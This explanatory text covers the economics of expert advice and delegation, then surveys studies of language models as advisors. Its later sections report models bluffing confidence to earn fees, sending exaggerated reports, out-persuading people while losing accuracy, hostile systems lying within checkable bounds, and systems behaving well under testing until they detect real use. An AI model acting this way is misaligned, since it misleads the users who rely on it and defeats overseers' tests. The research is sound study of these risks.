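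In *Testing an informational theory of legislation*, Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012) used roll-call votes to study which committees the House sends bills to. They found that biased sponsors' bills tend to go to committees with a similar bias, while unbiased sponsors' bills go on average to roughly unbiased committees. They interpret this as support for the informational theory. But the same pattern could arise if members who want high farm subsidies both write farm bills and sit on the Agriculture Committee.

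Outliers would not refute the informational theory anyway. In *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, the committee has to get its information from a lobbyist, and the legislature can gain by appointing a biased committee. Suppose the lobbyist's bias is 0.3. He cannot credibly tell an unbiased committee anything, so the legislature's loss is 0.083. If the legislature lets a committee with a bias of 0.15 set the policy, the lobbyist and the committee are only 0.15 apart, and he can credibly send one of two messages. The legislature's loss falls to 0.066, even though the committee uses the information for its own aims.

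### Letting the expert decide

Under the closed rule in the running example, the committee can in effect get any policy except those between 0.5 and 0.9. The House's veto creates this gap, which hurts both sides. If the House passed every bill, its loss would be 0.010 instead of 0.015. Wouter Dessein found in 2002 that keeping a veto usually makes a decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

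A legislature has to vote on laws, but it can authorise an agency to make rules that take effect without another vote. Lupia and McCubbins observe in *Who Controls?* (1994) that legislatures around the world delegate policymaking to experts and then accept the experts' proposals without question or amendment.

Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis posed the general problem of which actions the decision-maker should let the expert choose from when she cannot pay him according to what he does. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved it in 1991 for cases that include the running example.

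Suppose the minister lets the toxicologist set any limit up to a cap *c*. He never wants a limit that is too low for her, so she needs no minimum. He sets θ + *b* when that is allowed, which costs her *b*². When θ is above *c* − *b*, he sets *c*. Her expected loss is therefore

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + ∫ (*c* − θ)² dθ, with θ running from *c* − *b* to 1,

which works out as

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

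Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², so the best cap is

*c* = 1 − *b*.

Substituting it gives a loss of

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

With *b* = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and her loss is 0.0087. The toxicologist reaches the cap whenever θ is above 0.8. In those cases θ averages 0.9, so she would choose the same limit if she knew only that he had reached the cap.

| Bias | Loss with talk | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
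|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The cap adds little when the bias is small, because most of the benefit comes from giving up control, but it is essential when the bias is large. At a bias of 0.4, full delegation is almost twice as bad for the minister as deciding without advice, while delegation with a cap is still better than deciding without advice.

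In 2008, Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted actions for much more general preferences and beliefs. The set can have gaps, but they show that a single unbroken range is best when the expert's preferences are close enough to the decision-maker's. They also give conditions under which a price cap is the best way to regulate a monopolist that knows more about its costs than the regulator does.

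### When keeping control is better

In the running example, delegation stops helping once the toxicologist's bias reaches half the width of the range in which θ might lie. Whether delegation helps therefore depends as much on the minister's uncertainty as on the toxicologist's bias. If the minister already knew θ to within 0.1 in either direction, she would gain nothing by letting an expert with a bias of 0.1 decide, even with the best cap.

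She may also know how biased he is but not in which direction. If his bias is 0.3 and equally likely to be upwards or downwards, her loss is 0.058 with plain talk, as we saw earlier, and 0.09 with full delegation. She can do slightly better than either by letting him choose any limit between 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces her loss to 0.054.

These comparisons assume that she cannot verify what the toxicologist tells her. If he has laboratory records he can show her and she knows the direction of his bias, she can learn θ exactly by assuming that anything he withholds weakens his case. She may also learn nearly everything if an expert with an opposing bias can contradict him. In either case she should keep the decision, because delegation would shift it towards his preference without making it better informed.

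Delegation also requires legislators to leave the agency's decisions alone. If the agency expects legislators to correct for its bias, the limit it sets becomes another cheap-talk message.

### Which agencies to trust

The delegation formulas imply what political scientists call the *ally principle*. A decision-maker should prefer an agent who shares her aims and give such an agent more discretion. In the running example, as the agent's bias grows, the decision-maker's loss rises and the best cap falls.

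In their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested the second part on major American laws passed after the Second World War. They measured how much authority each law gave to the executive and how tightly it constrained that authority. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, as the ally principle predicts. They also argue that Congress chooses between writing detailed laws through its committees and leaving the details to agencies based on which has fewer political drawbacks. However, party control is only a rough measure of disagreement, and a count of legal provisions does not measure how freely an agency acts in practice.

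The first part of the principle assumes that the candidates differ only in their aims. If an unbiased aide knew only which third of the scale θ lies in, the minister's loss would be 0.0093, slightly higher than her loss with the biased toxicologist and a cap. If the aide knew which quarter, her loss would be 0.0052, so she should choose the aide. An adviser who disagrees with her may also work harder to find evidence, as Che and Kartik showed.

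A government may even delegate to someone with different aims because its own promises are not credible. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government tempted to let inflation rise can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The public then expects lower inflation, though it would not have believed the government's own promise to keep inflation low.

### Formal and real authority

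A legislature that keeps the right to overrule an agency may rarely be able to use it well. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Someone with formal authority who knows too little to improve on a recommendation will approve it, which gives real authority to whoever made the recommendation.

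They also showed that closer supervision can discourage the people being supervised from finding things out. Suppose a committee oversees an agency, and each tries to find a policy better than the status quo. With probability *E*, the committee finds the policy that is best for it and imposes it. Otherwise it accepts whatever the agency recommends, and 90 percent of the agency's recommendations are also best for the committee. The agency works less hard if it expects the committee to overrule it, so suppose its chance of finding a policy is 0.9(1 − *E*). The committee then gets its best policy with probability

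*E* + 0.81(1 − *E*)².

This is 81 percent if the committee never looks into the matter itself, but only 71 percent if *E* is 0.25 and 70 percent if *E* is 0.5. The committee does better with oversight than without it only when *E* is above about 0.77. It would therefore lose from moderate oversight even if oversight required no resources. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can gain by having too many subordinates to supervise closely, because each then has more reason to take the initiative.

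The more closely an agency shares the committee's aims, the more the committee loses by discouraging its work. If only half of the agency's recommendations were best for the committee, the probabilities would be 45 percent without oversight and 61 percent with *E* at 0.5.

### When a more competent agency says less

A well-informed agency may be less willing to share what it knows. In *Competence and Advice* (2024), Denisenko, Hafer and Landa study an advisor who prefers policies closer to the status quo than the leader does. The advisor can withhold evidence but not falsify it, and receives a reward for showing it. In one example, an ambassador knows about corruption in a foreign country but suspects that the leader wants to use the information against a political rival.

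Suppose the best policy for the leader has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the status quo is 0. The advisor wants policy to move only a quarter as far from 0 as the leader does. If the evidence would lead the leader to choose a policy *m*, the advisor's loss is (3/4)²*m*² from showing it and (1/4)²*m*² from withholding it. The advisor therefore shows it only if the reward for doing so is at least *m*²/2. With a reward of 0.125, the advisor shows only evidence that would move policy by 0.5 or less.

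A leader can do better with a less competent advisor. An advisor who knows the best policy exactly will show the evidence only 38 percent of the time, and the leader's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.97. If the advisor's evidence is instead so noisy that sharing all of it would lower the leader's loss by only one-eighth, it rarely justifies a large change in policy. The advisor therefore shows it 84 percent of the time, and the leader's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.95.

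One remedy is to require the advisor to disclose everything. If the advisor already has the evidence, this helps the leader, especially when the advisor is highly competent. But if the advisor still has to gather the evidence, the requirement may discourage it from doing so. Denisenko and colleagues find that the advisors it discourages are the competent ones, so in that case the leader should impose it only on relatively incompetent agencies.

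## How language models behave as advisors in these games

Researchers can use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as the advisor in these games. They give it a written description of the state and the payoffs, then record the message it produces. The model doesn't actually receive the payoffs, so these experiments show how it acts on an interest assigned to it, not whether it has interests of its own.

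### The true value plus the bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the cheap-talk game of the running example. Four (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. In each prompt, the experimenters gave the model θ, the sender's bias and the action the sender wanted from the receiver, and asked for one short message. They collected 39,569 messages.

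A statistical program played the receiver. For each message, it estimated the average θ from what the same model had sent under the same conditions, and chose that value. The experimenters then measured how much of the uncertainty about θ the messages removed, with 0 percent for babbling and 100 percent for full revelation:

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Uncertainty removed in that equilibrium | Uncertainty removed by the models |
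|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models' messages conveyed less information when the bias was larger, as theory predicts, but still 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as in the most informative equilibrium. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16 percent of its messages.

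The models typically sent a single number, the true value plus the bias. They did not divide the scale into intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The reports were almost equally informative whether the prompt instructed the model to maximise its payoff or stated that accurate and honest communication was important.

A level-1 advisor makes the same claim as the models, whereas people in cheap-talk experiments differ in how many levels of reasoning they use. The models' numbers were informative but false, so the models were not strictly honest. A receiver can easily correct the error, and even one who took every number at face value would lose only about 0.014 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.035 in the equilibrium.

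### Why vagueness would not have paid

Hiding information would not have helped the models. The program fitted its responses to each model's messages, so it subtracted the constant exaggeration and recovered θ. At a bias of 0.12, a model that reveals everything to such a receiver has a loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 if it sent the two equilibrium messages instead.

This receiver learns whatever rule the model follows, so the model is in the position of an advisor who has committed to a rule. In this game, such an advisor does best by being completely honest. If the receiver were a minister who had already settled on a fixed discount, the model could gain by exaggerating further. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where an advisor gains by being vague.

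The experimenters also tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium if asked. They explained that it consists of ordered intervals and told each model how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four other models almost never did. Following the hint increased the model's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as the theory implies for this receiver.

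A model can state a correct interval without working out the equilibrium, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appeared in its training data. In another test, the prompt asked for two more intervals than an equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash disregarded the requested number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 complied, using labels such as "Interval 9", so it may fit a partition to whatever number it receives.

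The experimenters' original analysis missed the reasoning models' success because their program took the first number in each message as a point on one scale. This works for a message such as "0.59", but the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the program classified the model as using two crude intervals.

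A separate flaw was that the method for counting intervals could never find more than two, because it added a penalty of 5.3 for each extra interval when the total error to explain was only about 17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected both flaws. They also added a check that compares the intervals stated in the text directly with the equilibrium. The success rates above come from this check.

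### An agent that earns a fee for being trusted

In the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues give the AI agent a different interest. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails to complete the task. In their experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5 or pay the agent 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones, and only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard. The user does better by delegating if the chance of success is above 60 percent, so she wants to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

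The game lasts two rounds, and the agent reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is more able (80 percent of its tasks are easy) or less able (20 percent are easy). She revises both beliefs after each round, but she finds out whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

Strategic agents do not report honestly in either round. In the second round they have no future business to protect, so they always report high confidence if it wins the fee. If every agent reported honestly in the first round, a high report would prove that the task was easy, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

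How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. If strategic agents always bluff, two-thirds of high reports are about easy tasks. The chance of success after a high report is then 62 percent, which is just enough for the user to delegate, but she would stop trusting the agent after one failure. A strategic agent that bluffs on a hard task is certain to earn the first fee but loses the second 85 percent of the time. It therefore always bluffs if the first fee carries more than 46 percent of the total weight.

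If the first fee matters less than that, the agent bluffs on 65 percent of hard tasks. It can't settle on a lower rate, because admitting low confidence earns it the second fee only if the user then thinks it is probably honest, and this requires most strategic agents to bluff. Bluffing would be safer if the user had a higher opinion of the agent, because the user would forgive a failure, and the agent would then bluff every time.

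### What the model did with the fee

Arghal and colleagues tested one model, gpt-oss-120b. The prompt included the model's true chance of success on each task, so errors in estimating its own ability could not explain its answers. The prompt also described the model as a strategic agent whose signal need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and on 56 percent of hard ones, even though the chances given in the prompt meant it would probably fail the hard ones.

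The language model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the first fee was weighted most heavily and always bluffing was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72 percent of the time. The experimenters had also asked it to predict its payoffs, and 95 percent of its choices were best given those predictions. But the predictions were too pessimistic about the user. On average, they implied a 68 percent chance that she would accept a high report when she was certain to accept it.

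The rate of bluffing also depends on the prompt's wording. It ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five versions, and the main results use the version with the lowest rate.

Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by combining the measured rates with the mathematical model of the user, without human participants. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who understands how the agent reports and interprets the reports perfectly would still lose about 48 percent, because the reports no longer contain some of the information she needs.

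The harm is greatest when the agent is not very able. At the measured rates, 88 percent of an able agent's high reports are about easy tasks, compared with about 30 percent of a less able agent's. If all agents are strategic, a user who believes their reports does better than she would with no agent only if more than 64 percent of the agents are able.

The same model also answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 percent and its accuracy 73 percent. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Among answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence, the share that were correct fell from 87 to 74 percent.

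### Why one study found more information than the other

Both results may reflect a habit of sending the message that matches the outcome the prompt assigns. In the cheap-talk game, that outcome rises with θ, so each state produces a different number and the receiver can work back to the truth. In the Confidence Game, the fee is the same for easy and hard tasks, so this habit leads to a report of high confidence in both cases, which removes the information the user needs. Allowing only two reports makes this worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model's confidence also became less informative on the mathematics questions.

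The instructions differed too. The benchmark gave the models a payoff rule and asked for a message, whereas the Confidence Game's prompt described the model as strategic and required it to compare the payoffs of each report before choosing. The model in the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b, was not among the benchmark's eight. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models in both games with similar instructions.

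A model trained by playing the game might behave in yet another way. In 2024, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan simulated Crawford and Sobel's game using reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. The advisor's messages tended to be less informative when its bias was larger. The language models in the benchmark had no such practice and got no feedback on what their messages achieved.

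### Models persuading models

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from online debates and other collections of human arguments. The receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 raised this rating by an average of 0.23 points. Over three rounds, it raised the rating by 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.23 to 0.44 for four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

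The choice of receiver mattered as much as the choice of advisor. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. No advisor can raise the average expectation of a receiver who has a correct prior and understands the advisor, so the gains suggest that these receivers did not fully discount one-sided arguments. Some of the movement, however, could come from the coarse scale.

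Training can make a small model more persuasive. Cheng and You rewarded Llama-3.2-3B for changing the receiver's views, and its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model also improved against two receivers it had not trained with, so it had not just learned one receiver's weaknesses.

Cheng and You took their framework from Bayesian persuasion, but their advisors write freely and are not committed to a reporting rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply this commitment through conversation by having the advisor describe how honest it is likely to be. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that he lies about four in five bad cars. The buyer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a praised car is to be good.

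When the prompt supplied the priors and payoffs and the advisor showed its calculation, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each persuaded language-model receivers 98 percent of the time. With ordinary persuasion, they succeeded 63 and 58 percent of the time, respectively. Training on successful conversations raised the success rate of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 51 to 95 percent.

A rational buyer should not accept this method, because the seller's statement about his honesty is itself cheap talk. The seller can say that he passes off only some of the bad cars as good even if he passes off all of them. The high success rates that He and colleagues report therefore suggest that the receivers applied Bayes' rule to a reporting rule they had no reason to believe the sender was following.

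*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also tested models in the role of judge. The cases came from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and the evidence was presented in a fixed order. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and two Llama models. The larger models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with the answers from Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' beliefs fitted less well.

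Large models could also follow instructions to misjudge evidence in a particular way, such as by underweighting the prior. Cheng and colleagues used these simulated judges to train small models as persuaders. Persuaders trained against judges with varied errors were 2.5 to 12 percent better at changing beliefs than those trained only against Bayesian judges, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

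A receiver who can calculate the whole game might also refuse a rule that leaves her no gain. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated persuasion as a negotiation over the reporting rule. In the prosecutor example, the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, so she can threaten to ignore it unless he makes it more accurate, at no loss to herself. In this account, the prosecutor's advantage comes partly from his ability to make the first and final offer. Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to compute the outcomes of such negotiations, and report that the outcomes agreed with their framework.

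### Effects on people

These games don't measure how far models can influence people. Cheng and You recruited 45 participants, but only to judge whether the simulated receiver had changed its mind in a reasonable way. They also cite a 2024 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues in which models' ratings of arguments' persuasiveness did not correlate well with people's judgements. A model that persuades another model may therefore be more or less persuasive with people.

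Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence of influence on decisions than a change on an opinion scale, because donors give up their own money.

Trials of personalisation have mainly measured opinions. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people who lacked such facts. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over a human debater.

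*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Further training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and better prompts by as much as 27 percent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

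In the earlier example with two possible judges, learning the judge's threshold raised the prosecutor's success rate by half. The facts used in these trials, such as age or party, may help much less because they reveal little about how much evidence a person needs. A model may also learn more about that threshold from the person's replies than from a profile.

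## Which assumptions AI advisors break

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the minister knows exactly how far the toxicologist's aims differ from hers. People who take advice from an AI system usually don't know how far its aims differ from theirs, and its developer may not know either.

Users' ignorance of a system's bias does not always give the system more influence. In an earlier example, a minister who knew the size of a 0.3 bias but not its direction learned more than one who knew both. But the first minister had the right probabilities for the two directions. A user who overestimates how closely a system shares her aims corrects its advice too little, which increases its influence.

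### How people misjudge an AI system's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found this kind of overestimate in an experiment from January 2025. They asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices, such as how much to bet or to give to a stranger. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on average when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

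| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the model's. People also expected the model to share their personal tastes. For each extra token a subject bet or gave away, their prediction for the model rose by 0.35 to 0.49 tokens. Predictions were no more accurate among subjects who used AI more often.

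By He and colleagues' measure, the predictions allowed for only 8 to 20 percent of the model's bias. Suppose the minister allows for a fifth of her advisor's bias, and the advisor reports θ + *b*, as language models typically did in the cheap-talk experiment. Her limit is then 0.8*b* too high. At *b* = 0.1 she loses 0.006, less than the 0.031 she would lose in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. At *b* = 0.5 she loses 0.16, about twice what she would lose by ignoring the advice.

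People who misjudge a system in this way may also be worse off when it improves. Suppose a user thinks the system's bias is half its actual size, and would lose 1 by deciding without studying the question. If the bias is 2.2, she expects a loss of 1.1², or 1.21, and doesn't use the system. If the developer cuts the bias to 1.8, she expects a loss of 0.9², or 0.81, so she hands over the decision unless studying the question takes little effort. When she hands it over, she actually loses 1.8², or 3.24.

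GPT-4o is an older model, and in this experiment it answered without reasoning first and had no information about the user. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the model will last longer, because people with different tastes cannot all be right about the same answer.

### An AI that may be a friend or an enemy

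A user cannot correct for a system's bias if she doesn't know whether it is trying to help or harm her. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give such a system. In their main example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice the hospital treats nobody, because treating everybody would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

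The hospital tells the AI system which patients have some attribute, such as a pattern in their heart rhythm, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The hospital can't check the answer directly, but it will reject any answer that contradicts the overall rate of 40 percent.

Suppose that 40 percent of patients have the attribute. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, so the hospital gets 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the system claims that nobody with the attribute does and that two-thirds of the others do. This lie fits the hospital's records because it implies the correct overall share of patients who need treatment, 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The hospital treats the 60 percent without the attribute, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

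The system can do less harm with a rarer attribute. If only 10 percent of patients have it, the system can get the hospital to treat the other 90 percent only by claiming that at least half of them need treatment. That would mean at least 45 percent of all patients need treatment, which the hospital knows is false. The system can therefore affect only the 10 percent with the attribute, and the hospital gets 0.1 at best and −0.1 at worst. The same argument applies to any attribute that fewer than 20 percent of patients have.

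If the hospital weights the best and worst cases by the chance that the system is friendly or hostile, its best choice is:

| Attribute it reveals | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile system is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Marks just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

This protection depends on how much the hospital already knows. If 48 percent of patients need treatment, the protection holds only if the attribute marks fewer than 4 percent of all patients, because a small lie is enough to make treating the rest look worthwhile. If fewer than a third need treatment, the system cannot redirect treatment to the unmarked majority, even when the attribute marks as many patients as need treatment.

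The hospital can do better still if it knows that an attribute might prove a patient's need for treatment but could never rule it out. Suppose that 30 percent of patients need treatment and that every patient, marked or not, has at least a 16 percent chance of needing it. An attribute that marks 16 percent of patients is then worth 0.16 at best and −0.11 at worst, so the hospital gains on average from using it even if the system is as likely to be hostile as friendly.

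Fudenberg and Liang consider only systems that are completely friendly or completely hostile. Their worst case also assumes that the attribute is as useful as possible to a hostile system, so the usual harm may be smaller.

### When to let the system decide

Fudenberg and Liang's hospital asks for advice and then makes the decision itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead examines when a person should let a system decide for her, given her uncertainty about its beliefs, goals and available options.

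Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should delegate every decision to an AI system only if she would rank the options as it does after learning its beliefs and aims. The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is wide enough for any disagreement to matter in at least one of them. It also assumes that both parties maximise expected payoffs, which they acknowledge is rarely true of people or AI systems.

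Delegating the decision whether to buy a bet at a price not yet known requires much less agreement. In one of their examples, a person thinks rain has a 50 percent chance, while a forecasting system gives it a 60 percent chance before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one. She will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, the system buys only before wet days. At any other price, it does what she would have done. She therefore never expects to lose by delegating, even though the system's forecasts are too close to 50 percent. If she could see a forecast of 60 percent, she would know that rain was certain and would pay 0.9 for a ticket that the system wouldn't buy.

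A system's greater accuracy can also outweigh some risk that it is hostile. In the running example, suppose the system probably has a bias of 0.1 but might instead be hostile and choose the worst possible limit in every state. With full delegation, the minister's loss is 0.01 if the system is merely biased and 0.58 if it is hostile, compared with 0.083 if she decides without advice. She should delegate fully only if the chance of hostility is below 13 percent. If she allows only limits between 0.3 and 0.7, the two losses become 0.022 and 0.22, and she can accept a chance of hostility of up to 30 percent.

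A user may be able to learn more about an AI system's aims by testing it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study how a user can expose or discipline a misaligned system through tests that it cannot distinguish from real use. But if some events occur only in real use, a system can behave well until it observes one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows that running more tests may then make no difference.

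### Copies of one model

A second copy of the same AI model may have the same information and aims as the first, whereas a second human advisor usually differs in at least one of these. If so, a user who counts the copies' agreement as independent support gives the model's advice too much weight.

Suppose ten advisors, each right 60 percent of the time, all say that the discharge is safe. A minister who was undecided should now be 98 percent sure if their errors are independent, but only 60 percent sure if they always make the same errors.

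Copies of a model probably fall between these extremes, because their answers vary from one run to the next. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent advisors, and no number of copies is worth more than two. Asking the same model repeatedly averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the mistakes that it learned in training.

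Shared aims cause a separate problem, because advisors with the same bias can't offset each other. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when several misaligned systems can together serve a user as well as an aligned one. Their condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs matches the user's, apart from a constant. In their example, each medical AI wants patients to get the best treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors a system, these preferences cancel out. Copies with the same bias can never meet the condition. In the running example, advisors with biases of 0.1 and −0.1 meet it, but advisors with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 do not.

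To see why the condition helps, suppose the user tries all the systems and adopts the one that serves her best. If none served her as well as an aligned system would, any developer could win her over by offering one that did. Her gain would be a weighted average of the developers' gains, so at least one developer would also gain and would make the offer. So in equilibrium she does as well as she would with an aligned system. The argument requires that she can judge the systems correctly before choosing and that the developers care about what she does.

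Collina and colleagues also tested whether language models given different instructions can meet the condition. They had models rate films under 100 variants of one instruction. The best weighted combination came substantially closer to people's average ratings than any single variant did. Combining copies of a model that have different instructions can therefore be more useful than relying on one copy. But if every variant overrates the same film, any average of them will overrate it too.

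A user might also give two copies opposite goals. In the debate method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. This could supply the opposition that Krishna and Morgan's rebuttal needs, if the instructions determine each copy's goal. If both copies instead keep the same goal from their training, they can collude more easily than the toxicologist and the economist, because neither copy would gain by breaking the bargain.

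### Options and arguments the user cannot check

The proof that advice never hurts on average assumes that the decision-maker can always take the action she would have chosen alone. A user who asks an AI system for a plan may have no plan of her own, so the system also determines which options she chooses from.

This gives the system power even over a user who knows all the facts. Suppose the minister knows that the best limit is 0.4, but can only accept the system's proposal or stop the discharge, which means a limit of 0. If the system wants the limit as high as possible, it can propose 0.79. She accepts, because 0.79 is slightly closer to 0.4 than 0 is. If she could add a proposal of her own, she would choose 0.4. The House gained by accepting such a restriction under the closed rule, but it knew that the committee's bias was small.

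A system that finds new options can also make the user much better off. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person faces one of three boxes at random and chooses whether to open it. The boxes contain gambles worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She opens a box only if its average value isn't negative, so she expects 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so it expects 1.9 when it faces one of the five at random. She would gain by delegating even if the agent charged her a fee of 1. But if the extra boxes contained only large losses that the agent wanted her to bear, its wider reach would hurt her.

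The user may also be unable to follow the system's arguments. Laboratory records keep the toxicologist honest only because the minister can read them. If she can't tell a sound proof from a convincing fake, showing her a proof is just cheap talk. And if she mistakes every convincing argument for a proof, the system can lead her to any action.

She can still use some of the methods that work when she can check only part of a case. For example, she can ask for a full account and then pick one step at random for an expert to verify. This works only if someone she trusts can judge the step.

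### A fixed model as a commitment

Collina and colleagues treat the release of a model as a commitment, because its fixed weights (the numbers learned in training) determine how it will continue any conversation. If release is a commitment, AI systems could have the same kind of influence as the prosecutor.

A user can also learn a model's reporting rule more easily than a person's. The minister cannot make the toxicologist judge the same river a thousand times, but she can run a model on a thousand past cases for which she knows the answers. If the model calls 43 percent of harmful discharges safe, her estimate of that rate will usually be within about three percentage points. She would learn less by counting only how often the model says "safe", as Lin and Liu's work on credible persuasion showed.

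The test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when she relies on it. The company that runs it may add hidden instructions, control which documents it sees, or update it after the test. The company could also generate several answers and send her only the one it prefers. If each answer independently had a 43 percent chance of passing a harmful discharge, a company that wanted the discharge passed would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one such answer in five tries.

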